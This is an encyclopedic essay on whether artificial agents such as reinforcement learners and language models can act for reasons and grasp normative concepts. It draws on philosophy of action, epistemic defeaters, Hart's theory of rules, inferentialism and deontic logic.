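# Whether artificial agents can acquire normative concepts and reason about reasons

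## What reasons, norms and concepts are

People use normative concepts, such as *ought*, *may*, *wrong* and *reason*, to judge actions and beliefs by a standard, and not only to describe them. Adults constantly act for reasons, ask whether those reasons are good, work out what they ought to do, and demand justifications from one another. Philosophers have argued for centuries over whether any other creature can do the same, and psychologists have tested young children and animals for some of these abilities. Artificial agents, meaning computer programs that choose actions or produce answers on their own, are the newest candidates. The distinctions philosophers first drew for humans and animals apply to these programs too.

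### Kinds of reason

Most philosophers of action distinguish the reasons there are for doing something from the reasons for which somebody does it. A *normative reason* is a fact that favours an action or a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses T. M. Scanlon's wording, "a consideration that counts in favour of" the response. A *motivating reason* is the consideration on which an agent acts or believes. The fact that a tax on sugary drinks will reduce obesity among children is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it. If she introduces it on that ground, the same fact is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which would be her motivating reason but not a normative reason for the tax.

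Motivating and normative reasons can each occur without the other. Derek Parfit imagines jumping into a canal because of a false belief, which gives him a motivating reason to jump but no normative one. If he has also failed to notice that the canal is frozen, he has a normative reason not to jump that doesn't motivate him.

Normative reasons can conflict. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. What a person ought to do depends on how the reasons compare. Facts that nobody could have known complicate this account. Judith Thomson described someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which by freak coincidence burns a neighbour badly. The person ought to leave the switch alone given all the facts, but flipping it is fine given what the person knows. Some philosophers therefore distinguish *objective* reasons,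 which are facts, from *subjective* reasons, which are things the agent believes and can make an action reasonable even when they are false.

An *explanatory reason* explains why someone acted, whether or not it favoured the action or guided the agent. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes that she has been unfaithful. If asked for his reason, he would cite her infidelity, not his own state of mind. But she is innocent, so the explanation has to be his belief rather than her infidelity. *Stage Setting*, a chapter on the main distinctions about reasons, adds a case in which the agent is wrong about why he made a choice. Someone on a hiring committee chooses candidate A and may sincerely give A's skills as the reason. But candidate B is equally skilful, and a hidden bias against B, rather than A's skills, explains the choice.

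Philosophers disagree about what a motivating reason is. Donald Davidson took it to be a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. Most philosophers now reject this, because people who deliberate think about the world and seldom about their own minds. They hold instead that the reason is either a fact or a proposition, true or false, that the agent believes. The dispute makes only a limited difference to whether a machine acts for reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, most accounts require the agent to believe or know the consideration. So on nearly any view, a machine that acts for reasons must have something that functions as a belief.

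### Acting in accordance with a reason and acting for it

The corrupt minister does what the reasons favour, but she does not do it for those reasons, so she acts merely *in accordance with* them. Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, give the example of a building on fire, which is a reason to leave. Someone who leaves because of the fire acts for that reason, while someone who happens to walk out to buy lunch acts only in accordance with it.

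One way to tell them apart is to ask what each would have done if there had been no fire. The first person would have left anyway. An agent is *reasons-responsive* if its behaviour would change in the right way when its reasons changed, and an experimenter can test for this by changing the reasons.

A person can respond to the right fact without responding to it as a moral reason. Suppose a man runs into a burning house because he can help a trapped child escape, but he cares only about the praise and reward he expects. Kant would have denied that his act had "moral worth". Philosophers disagree about what the man lacks. Some say he lacks a desire to save the child for the child's own sake. Others say he lacks a kind of knowledge, such as knowledge that the child's danger is a reason to act. On the second view an agent needs more, since such knowledge seems to require the concept of a reason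 or something close to it.

### Rain at the window

Beliefs rest on reasons too, and those reasons can fail. For example, a person indoors hears pattering at the window and believes that it is raining. The pattering is her evidence. It seems to favour the belief, and she holds the belief because of it. She then learns that a sprinkler is hitting the glass.

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, call such a discovery a *defeater* because it removes some or all of the belief's justification. The word has legal origins. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart borrowed "defeasibility" from property law and applied it to contracts, which can meet all the usual conditions and still fail because of fraud or incapacity.

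*Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of defeater by the response each calls for. An *overriding defeater* is evidence that the belief is false, so one should replace it with its negation. If the person looks out and sees a dry street, she should conclude that it is not raining. An *undermining defeater* gives her a reason to drop the belief without giving her a reason to believe the opposite. The sprinkler is an undermining defeater because it explains the noise but does not show that it isn't raining.

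Some invented numbers make the difference visible. Say she put the chance of rain at 20 per cent before she heard anything, and that she would hear such a sound 90 per cent of the time in rain and 5 per cent of the time in dry weather. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 / 0.22,

or about 82 per cent. Now let her see a dry street, a sight she would have 1 per cent of the time in rain and 90 per cent of the time otherwise. The chance of rain drops to about 5 per cent, well below where she started. If she finds the sprinkler instead, she would have heard the pattering whether it rained or not. The sound no longer favours rain, and she is back at 20 per cent. (Perhaps a little lower, since few people water a garden in the rain. Real discoveries often defeat a belief in both ways at once.)

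The dry street is *first-order evidence*, because it bears directly on the weather. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how good one's other evidence is. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey 2025) describes it as evidence about the "good standing" of the first-order evidence. The sprinkler is higher-order evidence about the pattering. In Niederl and Virányi's version, a witness, Amy, reports rain, and one then learns that she is unreliable. Her unreliability changes how much her report counts, but it isn't evidence for or against rain.

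A sprinkler is also an ordinary object, so a creature that sees one might stop expecting rain without thinking about evidence. Melis and Monsó therefore concentrate on underminers that contain an evaluation, such as "this source is unreliable". They argue that to respond properly to one of these, a subject has to identify a piece of information as evidence and judge that it is likely to mislead.

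It also matters whether the defeater is the sprinkler itself or her discovery of it. Philosophers who count facts as defeaters will say that the running sprinkler already keeps her from *knowing* that it is raining, even if it happens to be raining. Those who count only mental states will say that her justification is unaffected until she finds out about the sprinkler. Tests of whether an agent can revise its beliefs concern the discovery, since an agent cannot respond to a sprinkler it doesn't know about.

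### Norms and normative concepts

A *norm* is a standard by which conduct or thought can be correct or incorrect. It differs from a regularity, such as starlings' habit of walking to food that is very close and flying to food that is farther off, which saves them energy. A starling that flies a short hop has made no mistake; at most, the ornithologist's description needs correcting. But when a driver runs a red light, the driver is at fault, and the rule doesn't need correcting.

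Hart gave the best-known account of what it takes for a group to have a rule. *Hart's Supposedly Refuted Theory of Rules* (2022) states it as two conditions: enough members of the group regularly behave in a certain way, and enough of them take a special attitude to that pattern, which Hart called "the internal point of view". Imagine two towns where men go bareheaded indoors. In one, they do so because the rooms are warm. In the other, they regard wearing a hat indoors as a lapse, criticise men who do it, and think the criticism fair when they receive it themselves. Only the second town has a rule, even though men go bareheaded indoors in both. Hart's first condition is more doubtful than the second, since people can hold one another to a rule that most of them break.

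Many norms are unwritten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) mentions rules about how close to stand to someone in conversation, alongside rules against theft and breaking promises. Norms also govern thought. A person who hears pattering may believe it is raining. If she finds that a sprinkler is making the sound but still believes in rain because of it, she has made an error, even if nobody rebukes her.

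A norm can exist without there being a reason to follow it. Arto Laitinen observes that even a bad norm, one that people have no reason to follow and ought to change, still classifies conduct as acceptable or unacceptable. An agent could therefore learn exactly which conduct a community accepts and have no view on whether anyone should follow its norms.

Melis and Monsó's working definition treats concepts as the building blocks of the propositions that a subject thinks. Two thoughts from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normativity in Metaethics* show what makes some concepts normative. "I shouldn't drink another Dr. Pepper" guides action, while "I've had two already" does not by itself. Philosophers often divide normative concepts into *evaluative* ones, such as *good*, and *deontic* ones, such as *ought*, as the encyclopedia entry *Evaluative vs. Deontic Concepts* does.

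A speaker can use a normative word without having the concept it expresses. An anthropologist can report that islanders think it wrong to whistle after dark, and correctly identify every act they consider wrong, while using "wrong" only to describe what they think. The islanders themselves use the word to judge actions and to correct themselves. If a machine sorts actions into "wrong" and "not wrong" as people would, its answers alone do not show which of these uses it has learned.

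### The claim that only humans respond to reasons

Aristotle, Thomas Aquinas, Descartes and Kant all held that rationality sets human beings apart from other animals. Whether they were right depends heavily on what "rational" means. Biologists often call behaviour rational if it reaches a goal efficiently, and the starlings meet this standard. Melis and Monsó object that the standard is too weak, because a digestive system might meet it. They attribute to Daniel Dennett a similarly permissive view, on which even a thermostat can count as a rational agent. A program that reliably maximises its score is rational in this weak sense, but that does not settle whether it is rational in the philosophers' sense, which requires believing and acting in response to reasons.

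Several influential modern philosophers have kept the human privilege in that stricter sense. Wilfrid Sellars placed knowledge in what he called the "space of reasons", where people justify what they say, and O'Shea stresses that Sellars included even purely naturalistic descriptions of the world. Donald Davidson held that a creature without language has no beliefs. For Robert Brandom, having concepts at all means taking part in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. John McDowell argued that concepts shape even perceptual experience in beings who can reflect, but not in other animals. Christine Korsgaard holds that we "constitute ourselves as agents" when we choose our actions by principles of practical reason (quoted in Silverstein, *Agency and Normative Self-Governance*).

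According to Melis and Blakey, this tradition and its critics disagree about whether a rational subject must think of reasons *as reasons*. The tradition holds that it must, while its critics hold that mere sensitivity to reasons can be enough. The stronger requirement need not be very intellectual. Niederl and Virányi say that a subject must grasp a fact as favouring a response and respond because of that, but they add that hardly any adult explicitly applies the concept of favouring.

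### Abilities that can come apart

"Can it respond to reasons?" combines several questions, which the example of the person at the window helps to separate. She acts for a reason if she takes her umbrella because of the pattering, but not if she would have taken it anyway. She reasons with "ought" and related terms if she can work out that she must return the umbrella, given that it is borrowed and that borrowers must return what they borrow. She judges evidence when she finds the sprinkler and stops relying on the sound. She follows a norm if she leaves the wet umbrella in the stand by the door because that is how people do it here, and would consider it a mistake to leave it on the carpet. She exchanges justifications if she can answer someone who asks why she thinks it is raining, and can defend or withdraw her claim when that person points at the lawn.

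An agent may have some of these abilities and lack others. A young child who looks for a toy in a red box and finds the box empty stops believing that the toy is there. But Melis and Blakey report that children struggle to explain the reasons for their beliefs until about age five or six. The man on the hiring committee justifies his choice fluently, but his justification has nothing to do with why he made it. A program can derive obligations from a written code without acting on any of them. Success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do the others, especially if the agent is a system whose history is unlike a child's.

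Language models have such a history. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, that produces text. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, developers give the network a huge amount of text, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make the piece that actually follows more probable. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no settled role. In *post-training*, the developers turn it into an assistant or an agent, usually first with examples of good answers and then with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries out answers or actions, receives a score for each, and is adjusted to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs.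 Because the pretraining text is full of people giving reasons, disputing them and blaming one another, a model can produce fluent justifications before it has carried out any task. Children, by contrast, revise their beliefs well before they can say why.

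## Whether acting for a reason requires concepts or language

A young child who stops looking for a toy in an empty box cannot yet explain why she stopped. Whether she stopped for a reason depends on the standard used. A demanding standard requires an agent to be able to think of its reason as a reason, which most of its defenders say requires language. A modest standard requires only that reasons guide the agent's behaviour flexibly enough. The two standards give nearly opposite results for machines. A program that plans its moves may meet the modest standard without using language. A language model can use language but may lack much else that acting for a reason requires.

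### The argument from reflection

Niederl (2021), in *Practical Animal Reasoning*, puts the demanding argument into logical notation. In words, it runs roughly like this:

1. An agent acts in the light of a reason only if it can reflect on that reason.
2. It can reflect on a reason only if it can think of it as a reason, and not merely as a fact.
3. To think of something as a reason, it must have the concept of a reason.
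4. Only an agent with a language can have that concept.
5. Therefore, an agent without a language cannot act in the light of reasons.

The premise about language needs the most support. Sellars and Brandom support it with a theory of what concepts are. Suppose a parrot has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and a person says the same of the same objects. Brandom, in *Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, explains that both are reliably disposed to respond to red things, as even artefacts can be, but only the person understands the report. According to Brandom, understanding it means knowing in practice what follows from it and what it follows from. The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet", or as implying "That's coloured". These are *material inferences*, which are good because of what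 the words mean, not their logical form.

It is unclear how much of this mastery a concept requires, since nobody can draw every inference that a claim permits. A three-year-old may know that red excludes green but not that scarlet is a shade of red. If she has part of the concept of red, then concepts come in degrees, and it becomes harder to show that no animal has any concepts. It also isn't obvious that mastering inferences requires speech. Brandom thinks it does because he regards inferring as fundamentally something people do with claims when they make them and ask one another for reasons. A critic who rejects that view of inferring can still accept the rest of his account of the parrot.

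Davidson's argument is more radical, since it would deny beliefs as well as reasons to creatures without language. He held that having beliefs requires having the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires a language. The blog Notes from the Wired retells his example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty. Someone with no belief about the coin would not be surprised. Davidson thought that being surprised involves being aware that what one believed differs from what is true, and therefore understanding that a belief can be false.

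The coin example shows that surprise requires a belief, but not that every believer must be capable of surprise in this self-aware form. The child at the empty box only has to notice that the toy isn't there and look somewhere else, which she can do without thinking about her earlier belief.

Davidson's readers also disagree about how much he meant to prove. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, reports that Davidson considered the ability to speak a language and interpret other speakers both necessary and sufficient for having beliefs, desires and similar attitudes. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, attributes to him the weaker conclusion that nobody could ever confirm that a creature without language thinks. If Couto is right, Davidson gives no reason to say that the child or a chimpanzee *lacks* reasons. Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*,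 answers the stronger version by defending the middle position that animals can have simple thoughts.

McDowell holds that hearing a pattering sound can justify a belief in rain only if the experience already draws on concepts, because a bare sensation cannot support or contradict a belief. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, is willing to grant something like this for the sake of argument, but replies that it would not settle whether reasons for action require concepts. She says that reasons for action are not reasons for believing that one should act, so an agent might need concepts to have grounds for its beliefs without needing them to have reasons for what it does.

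### Acting in the light of facts

Hans-Johann Glock rejects the premise that acting in the light of a reason requires reflecting on it. His *Agency, Intelligence and Reasons in Animals* (2019) starts from simple behaviour. In Niederl's summary, behaviour becomes action when an animal can respond to the same stimulus in different ways, as a dog can once it has learned not to attack strangers, and when its beliefs are separate from its desires. A leopard frog supposedly snaps its tongue at any black spot, whether or not the spot is a fly and whether or not the frog is hungry, so a single state serves as both its belief and its desire. A pig that looks for mud only when it wants to wallow meets both conditions.

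Glock then sides with the philosophers who take reasons to be facts rather than states of mind. On this view, to have a reason for taking an umbrella, a person needs to be aware of the weather but not of her own beliefs. So an animal that acts on the facts as it perceives them acts in the light of reasons, even if it never classifies them as reasons. Glock adds that requiring reflection first would lead to a regress, because a creature couldn't develop the ability to reflect on its reasons if it had none. One could reply that the ability to have reasons and the ability to reflect on them might develop together, as buying and selling must have done.

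In *Beyond Assimilationism and Differentialism*, Keil objects that nobody takes an umbrella because of rain they haven't noticed. Glock allows for this by adding that agents act on facts "as they see them", but Keil thinks this addition concedes the point. He argues that a fact becomes a reason only when somebody adopts it as one in answer to the question "why?", which animals neither ask nor answer. An observer can judge a pig's trip to the mud sensible given the facts, but the pig itself has not judged what counts in favor of going.

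Keil is right that facts alone are not enough for acting for a reason, but his conclusion follows only if adopting a fact as a reason requires being able to offer it as one. Stephen Butterfill's *Two kinds of purposive action* proposes a looser connection, on which people who act for reasons know that they could explain themselves if they had to, even when they are not actively thinking about the reasons. Even this would exclude most young children, who cannot yet explain their beliefs. *Animal Agency* begins from the observation that animals hunt, build dams and store food, which makes it natural to suspect a theory of action that excludes them. Neither consideration refutes Keil, who accepts that infants and animals are hard cases and says that gradual development is compatible with a large difference between its beginning and its end.

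In a more ambitious reply, Niederl accepts for the sake of argument that an agent must think of reasons as reasons, but denies that it needs language to do so. He relies on Glock's own account of concepts as abilities, and on research suggesting that some animals attribute intentions to others.

### Islands of practical rationality

Hurley defends the modest standard in the most detail. Her argument, in numbered form, is:

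1. An agent acts for reasons of its own if what it does depends flexibly on both its ends and its information about means, and if it can make mistakes in pursuing those ends.
2. An agent can meet these conditions in one kind of situation and still be unable to reason in the same way elsewhere.
3. An agent with full conceptual abilities can carry a pattern of reasoning over from one subject to another.
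4. Therefore, an agent can act for reasons of its own without full conceptual abilities.

Hurley calls an action's joint dependence on ends and information *holism*, and uses Heyes and Dickinson's work with rats to show that it can be partial. Rats keep approaching the place where food arrives even when approaching it prevents the food from coming, but they press a lever less when pressing stops producing food. So lever pressing, unlike approaching, depends on what the rat has learned about how to get food. The pattern reverses when experimenters make sugar unattractive by associating it with nausea. The rats immediately approach the sugar less, but they keep pressing the lever for it until they encounter it again.

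Hurley's best example of a reason that an animal can act on in one context but not in another comes from a chimpanzee called Sheba. The psychologist Sarah Boysen offered Sheba two dishes of sweets. Whichever dish Sheba pointed to went to another chimpanzee, and Sheba got the other one. Sheba kept pointing to the fuller dish, so she kept getting fewer sweets. Boysen then replaced the sweets with numerals, which Sheba had already learned, and Sheba at once began pointing to the smaller number. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba went back to pointing to the fuller dish. Hurley suggests that the numerals let Sheba act on a reason that she could not use with real sweets in front of her.

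Perhaps Sheba had the reason all along but couldn't stop herself reaching for the bigger pile. Boysen's group later tested several chimpanzees with a numeral in one dish and sweets in the other. If failure to hold back were the whole problem, this should have been especially hard, because a numeral has no appeal to compete with that of the sweets. Three chimpanzees did as well as they did with two numerals, and two performed at chance. Hurley thinks the result favours her reading, but she says her argument depends only on context-bound reasons being possible, not on this example.

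Human reasoning can be context-bound too. In a test devised by Peter Wason, people see four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7, and have to say which ones to turn over to check the rule that a card with D on one side has 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, and 90 to 95 per cent of people get it wrong. They do much better with rules of the form "if you take a benefit, you must meet a requirement", where the task is to catch cheats. Hurley says people's use of language shows that they have general abilities, which they sometimes fail to exercise, so she doesn't conclude that they lack concepts. Sheba can't be defended in this way, and the defence becomes problematic when applied to language models, because they produce so much verbal evidence.

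Hurley's condition that an agent can make mistakes is harder to meet. A thermostat adjusts its output to reach a target, so it has a simple kind of holism. But nothing makes it true that a faulty thermostat is failing to keep the room at 20 degrees rather than succeeding at keeping it at 17. Hurley proposes that an agent can make mistakes if its control is complex enough and it has a history, such as evolution, that gives its parts functions, though she admits she has no conclusive argument for this. She also points out that concepts don't remove the difficulty. If someone reasons correctly about who outranks whom but fails with the same pattern elsewhere, we still have to explain why they are making a mistake in following the general rule rather than correctly following a rule that covers only rank. Saul Kripke raised this kind of puzzle about people with full conceptual abilities.

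Some of the disagreement is about the word "concept". Hurley doesn't object if others say that a rat that behaves flexibly has rudimentary concepts, as long as they agree that it can act for reasons without having full concepts.

### Whether the agent must be aware of itself

Neo-Kantians such as Korsgaard object instead that flexibility does not make a reason the agent's *own*. They hold that this requires an agent to be conscious of itself as the one deciding and able to ask whether to act on an inclination.

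Hegarty (2025), in *Practically Rational Animals*, takes a position between the neo-Kantians and their critics. He argues that if animals reason about means in ways that involve individual innovation, they are probably self-conscious. For example, a bird that bends a wire into a hook to get food must represent a hook that doesn't yet exist and combine this with its goal. Hegarty thinks the best explanation is that the bird represents itself, though without a concept of itself. He compares this to the role of "I" in human action. A shopper may know that somebody's torn bag is leaving a trail of sugar but do nothing until he realises that the bag is his.

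The rival explanation is that evolution or social learning may have selected birds whose states combine in useful ways, without any bird doing the combining itself. Hegarty's argument therefore depends on how new the behaviour is to the individual bird. The same question arises for a machine whose training has already selected behaviour that works.

### Testing by changing the reasons

In their work on moral responsibility, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza turned reasons-responsiveness into a counterfactual test of the mechanism behind an action, such as deliberation or habit. They hold the mechanism fixed, suppose that the agent had sufficient reason to do something else, and ask whether the agent would recognise that reason and whether the agent would act on it. They call the capacity to recognise such reasons *receptivity* and the capacity to act on them *reactivity*. For responsibility,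 they require the agent to recognise reasons in a regular, intelligible pattern, but to act on such a reason in only one possible case.

Suppose the person at the window takes an umbrella because of the pattering. We can test whether she responds to reasons by letting her discover that the sound comes from the sprinkler. If she sees that she no longer has grounds for expecting rain and leaves the umbrella behind, she is both receptive and reactive. If she sees this but takes the umbrella anyway, out of weakness or stubbornness, she has only been receptive on this occasion.

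A thermostat would also have behaved differently in a warmer room, so one changed outcome proves very little. An experimenter has to vary many reasons, including some the agent has never encountered. Even then, the test leaves the main dispute open, because it measures only how behaviour depends on reasons. A follower of Brandom can accept every result and still deny that the agent has the concept of a reason.

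### Agents that search ahead

Reinforcement-learning agents suit this test well because their designers know what information the agents have. Such an agent uses its rewards to learn a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each state of its world. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) distinguishes *model-free* agents, which have no model of their world, from *model-based* agents, which also use a learned or supplied model to predict the results of actions and to plan.

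An invented example brings out the difference. An agent has always found sugar, worth 10, behind the left door and water, worth 4, behind the right. A simple model-free agent stores only a value for each door, picks the door with the higher value, and updates that value after each visit:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value).

If sugar then becomes worthless, the left door's value falls from 10 to 9 after one visit and to 8.1 after two, and the agent goes through that door nine times before the value drops below 4. A model-based agent stores where the left door leads separately from what sugar is worth, so it goes right as soon as it has sugar's new value. Hurley's rats are somewhere in between, since they had to encounter the spoiled sugar again before they stopped working for it.

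Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, concludes that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He argues that those that search ahead with a model can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The example of the two doors suggests why searching matters. The information that sugar is on the left favours going left when sugar is the goal and going right when sugar is to be avoided, so the same information can serve different ends, which is Hurley's holism. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats modelling the outcomes of one's possible actions as the essential property of agency, so the model-free system at the doors would not count as an agent.

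Can such an agent make mistakes, or is it only a complex thermostat? In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin proposes that a system's history can set standards for what it does, much as evolution does for animals. If training kept the settings that won chess games, then a move that needlessly loses the game is a mistake rather than a successful attempt to lose.

Whether the goals are the agent's own is less clear. Millière and Buckner (2026) report in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that Butlin later distinguished agency from desire. On this view, an agent has desires only if it uses its goals in practical reasoning and has acquired an integrated set of them through learning. Most agents built from language models get their goals from designers, so they don't have desires in this sense. But a rat did not choose to like sugar either, so an outside origin alone can't disqualify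 a goal. Keil and Brandom would instead exclude the planning agent because it cannot offer its prediction to anyone as a justification.

### Language models and the inferences they draw

Language models routinely answer why-questions. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, argue that Brandom's theory of meaning fits these models better than theories based on truth or on which words occur together. They use Sellars's example of the step from "A is an apple" to "A is a fruit". Sellars thought this step was good as it stands, though many logicians would say it needs the further premise that all apples are fruit. He called such inferences material. A language model learns many of them from text, without anyone programming rules of logic into it, and Arai and Tsugawa conclude that its inferences are material.

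They treat negative feedback from human raters during post-training as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and so as a counterpart to norms. This is the weaker half of their case, because ratings explain how a model's answers come to match a standard but don't show whether the model treats the standard as binding on itself. A trainer could withhold a nut whenever a parrot says "red" to something green, and the parrot would become more accurate without grasping a single inference.

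A current language model handles these inferences far better than the parrot. It can produce the statements that nothing is red and green all over and that whatever is scarlet is coloured. But Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether the correlations a model has learned amount to inferential roles or only simulate them. They describe research in which models, like people, did better on Wason's card task and similar problems when the content was familiar or believable. In another study, a model had a general circuit for syllogisms that its knowledge of the world could override. This resembles Hurley's description of people who have a general ability but don't always use it.

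Arai and Tsugawa admit four tensions in their reading:

- Brandom reserves concepts for rational beings, and they leave open whether language models really use concepts.
- His theory deals in whole propositions, while a model processes continuous lists of numbers.
- He treats assertion as the basic act of speech, and it is unclear whether anything in a model's organisation separates assertions from greetings or commands.
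- He holds that the world itself has a conceptual structure, whereas Arai and Tsugawa interpret models without reference to the world.

The mismatch between propositions and numbers may matter least. Hurley warns against expecting the machinery of a mind to mirror the structure of its thoughts, and nobody has found sentences in the brain. The question about genuine concepts is much more serious, because the inferentialist reading was supposed to help answer it.

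Davidson's standard is no easier to apply. If speaking and interpreting a language is sufficient for having beliefs, a language model seems a strong candidate. But Millière and Buckner also describe how Levinstein and Herrmann looked for belief-like states inside models by testing classifiers that others had designed to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. The classifiers did worse than chance on negations of the same statements. This counts more against the method than against the models having beliefs, but it doesn't confirm that they have them.

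### Contact with the world

A person who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary alone will go from symbol to symbol without reaching the things they stand for. Stevan Harnad called this the grounding problem, and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued similarly in 2020 that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. If they are right, a text-only model that writes "it is raining" has no thought about rain, so rain cannot be its reason for anything.

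Arai and Tsugawa accept that such models have no contact with the world except through people. They borrow McDowell's phrase for thought unchecked by experience, "frictionless spinning in a void". They imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training text with "Apples are rainbow-colored", which the model would probably come to believe. But this example can be used against them, because a child whose teachers all lied about apples would also have a false belief, and it would be false because it was *about* apples. If the model is wrong in the same way, its states must already concern something outside the text.

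Millière and Buckner survey several replies to the grounding objection. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen appeal to the theory that names refer through a chain of use leading back to the thing named. People can talk about a physicist even if they know only the name, so a model might inherit reference from the people who wrote its training text. Critics answer that a speaker must intend to use the name as others do. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière instead argue that post-training can select a model's internal states because they help to produce factually accurate answers, which would give those states the function of representing the world. If so, having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

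This last reply bears most directly on reasons, since it would also explain how a model could be mistaken. A text-only model can't hear pattering or see a sprinkler, but a user can tell it about both and test whether its advice about the umbrella changes. Its lack of senses limits the reasons it can respond to, but doesn't show that it can respond to none.

The table applies each standard to the agents discussed here. Several entries for machines extend a philosopher's conditions to cases the philosopher did not discuss. The table omits McDowell's standard because it would exclude every agent except the adult human, at least if a language model receives only text.

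| Agent | Masters inferences (Sellars, Brandom) | Has a language and the concept of belief (Davidson) | Combines means and ends flexibly and can be mistaken (Hurley) | Acts in the light of facts (Glock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No | No | No |
| Parrot, judged only by its "That's red" | No | No | No | No |
| Rat pressing a lever | No | No | Yes, in part | Probably |
| Chimpanzee | No | No | Yes, in some contexts | Yes |
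| Model-free learner | No | No | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Learner that searches ahead | No | No | Yes, if training supplies a standard of error | Yes, if its goals count as its own |
| Language model | In its answers, yes; otherwise disputed | Disputed | Plausible when it works as an agent | Depends on the grounding objection |
| Adult human | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

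## Reasoning with "must", "may" and "ought"

Suppose someone has borrowed a neighbour's umbrella. "You must return it" implies "You may return it" and rules out "You may keep it", but it does not imply "You will return it". Someone who failed to infer "may" from "must", and who did infer "will", would not understand "must", however often they used the word in the right places. Sellars and Brandom explained understanding "red" as mastering material inferences, and their account extends naturally to normative words. On this view, having the concept of obligation means knowing what follows from an obligation and what doesn't.

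### The logic of obligation

Deontic logic is the formal study of obligation and permission. Georg Henrik von Wright gave it its modern form in 1951. In the standard version, OA means "it is obligatory that A" and ¬ means "not". PA, "it is permitted that A", is short for ¬O¬A, so you may return the umbrella if you have no obligation not to return it.

To see which inferences are valid, imagine every course of events in which people meet all their obligations, and call these the acceptable ones. OA is true if A happens in all of them, and PA is true if A happens in at least one. Three results follow:

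- OA implies PA. If you return the umbrella in every acceptable course of events, and there is at least one, then you return it in at least one.
- ¬PA implies ¬OA. This is the contrapositive of the first inference, meaning the same step taken backwards, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other.
- OA does not imply A, because what actually happens may not be acceptable.

The third result separates this "must" from the one in "It must be raining". The person at the window has to withdraw that claim if it turns out to be dry outside. She doesn't have to withdraw "I must return the umbrella" if she keeps it, because the obligation still holds and she has done something wrong.

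Even the step from "must" to "may" depends on the assumption that some course of events is acceptable. Suppose someone has promised the same umbrella to two friends, Ann and Ben, for the same afternoon. If she must give it to Ann and must also give it to Ben, then giving it to Ann is both obligatory and forbidden, because she can't give it to both. Defenders of the standard system reply that only the weightier promise creates a real obligation. Philosophers who believe in genuine moral dilemmas prefer to weaken the logic.

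### Ross's paradox and free choice

In 1941 Alf Ross pointed out an awkward consequence of treating obligation this way. "You must post the letter" implies "You must post the letter or burn it", because if you post the letter in every acceptable course of events, then in every one of them you post it or burn it. Yet hardly anyone would draw this conclusion, since a person who burned the letter could claim to have met the second obligation.

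The usual defence is that this person has still broken the original obligation, so nobody can use the logic as an excuse. On this view, the conclusion is strictly true but sounds false because "post it or burn it" normally suggests that either will do, which is misleading here.

Free-choice permission causes the opposite trouble, because here people draw an inference that the logic does not allow. Told "You may take the umbrella or the raincoat", anyone would conclude that they may take the umbrella. But the sentence is true in standard deontic logic if there is one acceptable course of events in which you take either, and that might be one in which you take the raincoat. Adding the missing inference as a new rule leads to disaster:

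1. You may take the umbrella.
2. Therefore, you may take the umbrella or burn the house down.
3. Therefore, you may burn the house down.

The second line follows from the first in the standard system, and the third follows from the second by the new rule, so we have to reject one of the two steps. Some logicians change the meaning of "or" or "may" to block the second line. Others keep the logic and say that speakers suggest free choice rather than state it, as in the defence against Ross. One piece of evidence for the second view is that "You may not take the umbrella or the raincoat" forbids both. If the unnegated sentence literally meant that each is allowed, its denial would mean only that at least one isn't.

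These disputes affect how to interpret test results, because a subject who departs from standard deontic logic may be confused, or may be correctly following ordinary English usage that the logic doesn't capture.

### Whether correct inference is enough

A program could draw every valid inference about obligations and then do nothing. Many philosophers think such a program would lack the concept *ought*, because the point of deciding what one ought to do is to settle what to do.

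Allan Gibbard says in *Thinking How to Live* (2003) that to conclude one ought to return the umbrella is roughly to plan to return it. Ralph Wedgwood's *The Nature of Normativity* (2007) stays closer to Brandom's picture. Wedgwood says the meaning of "ought" comes from a rule of practical reasoning, just as the meaning of "and" comes from the rules for reasoning with it. Accepting "I ought to return the umbrella" commits someone to making its return part of their plan. A thinker who has the concept must have some disposition to follow this rule, even if they sometimes fail to do so.

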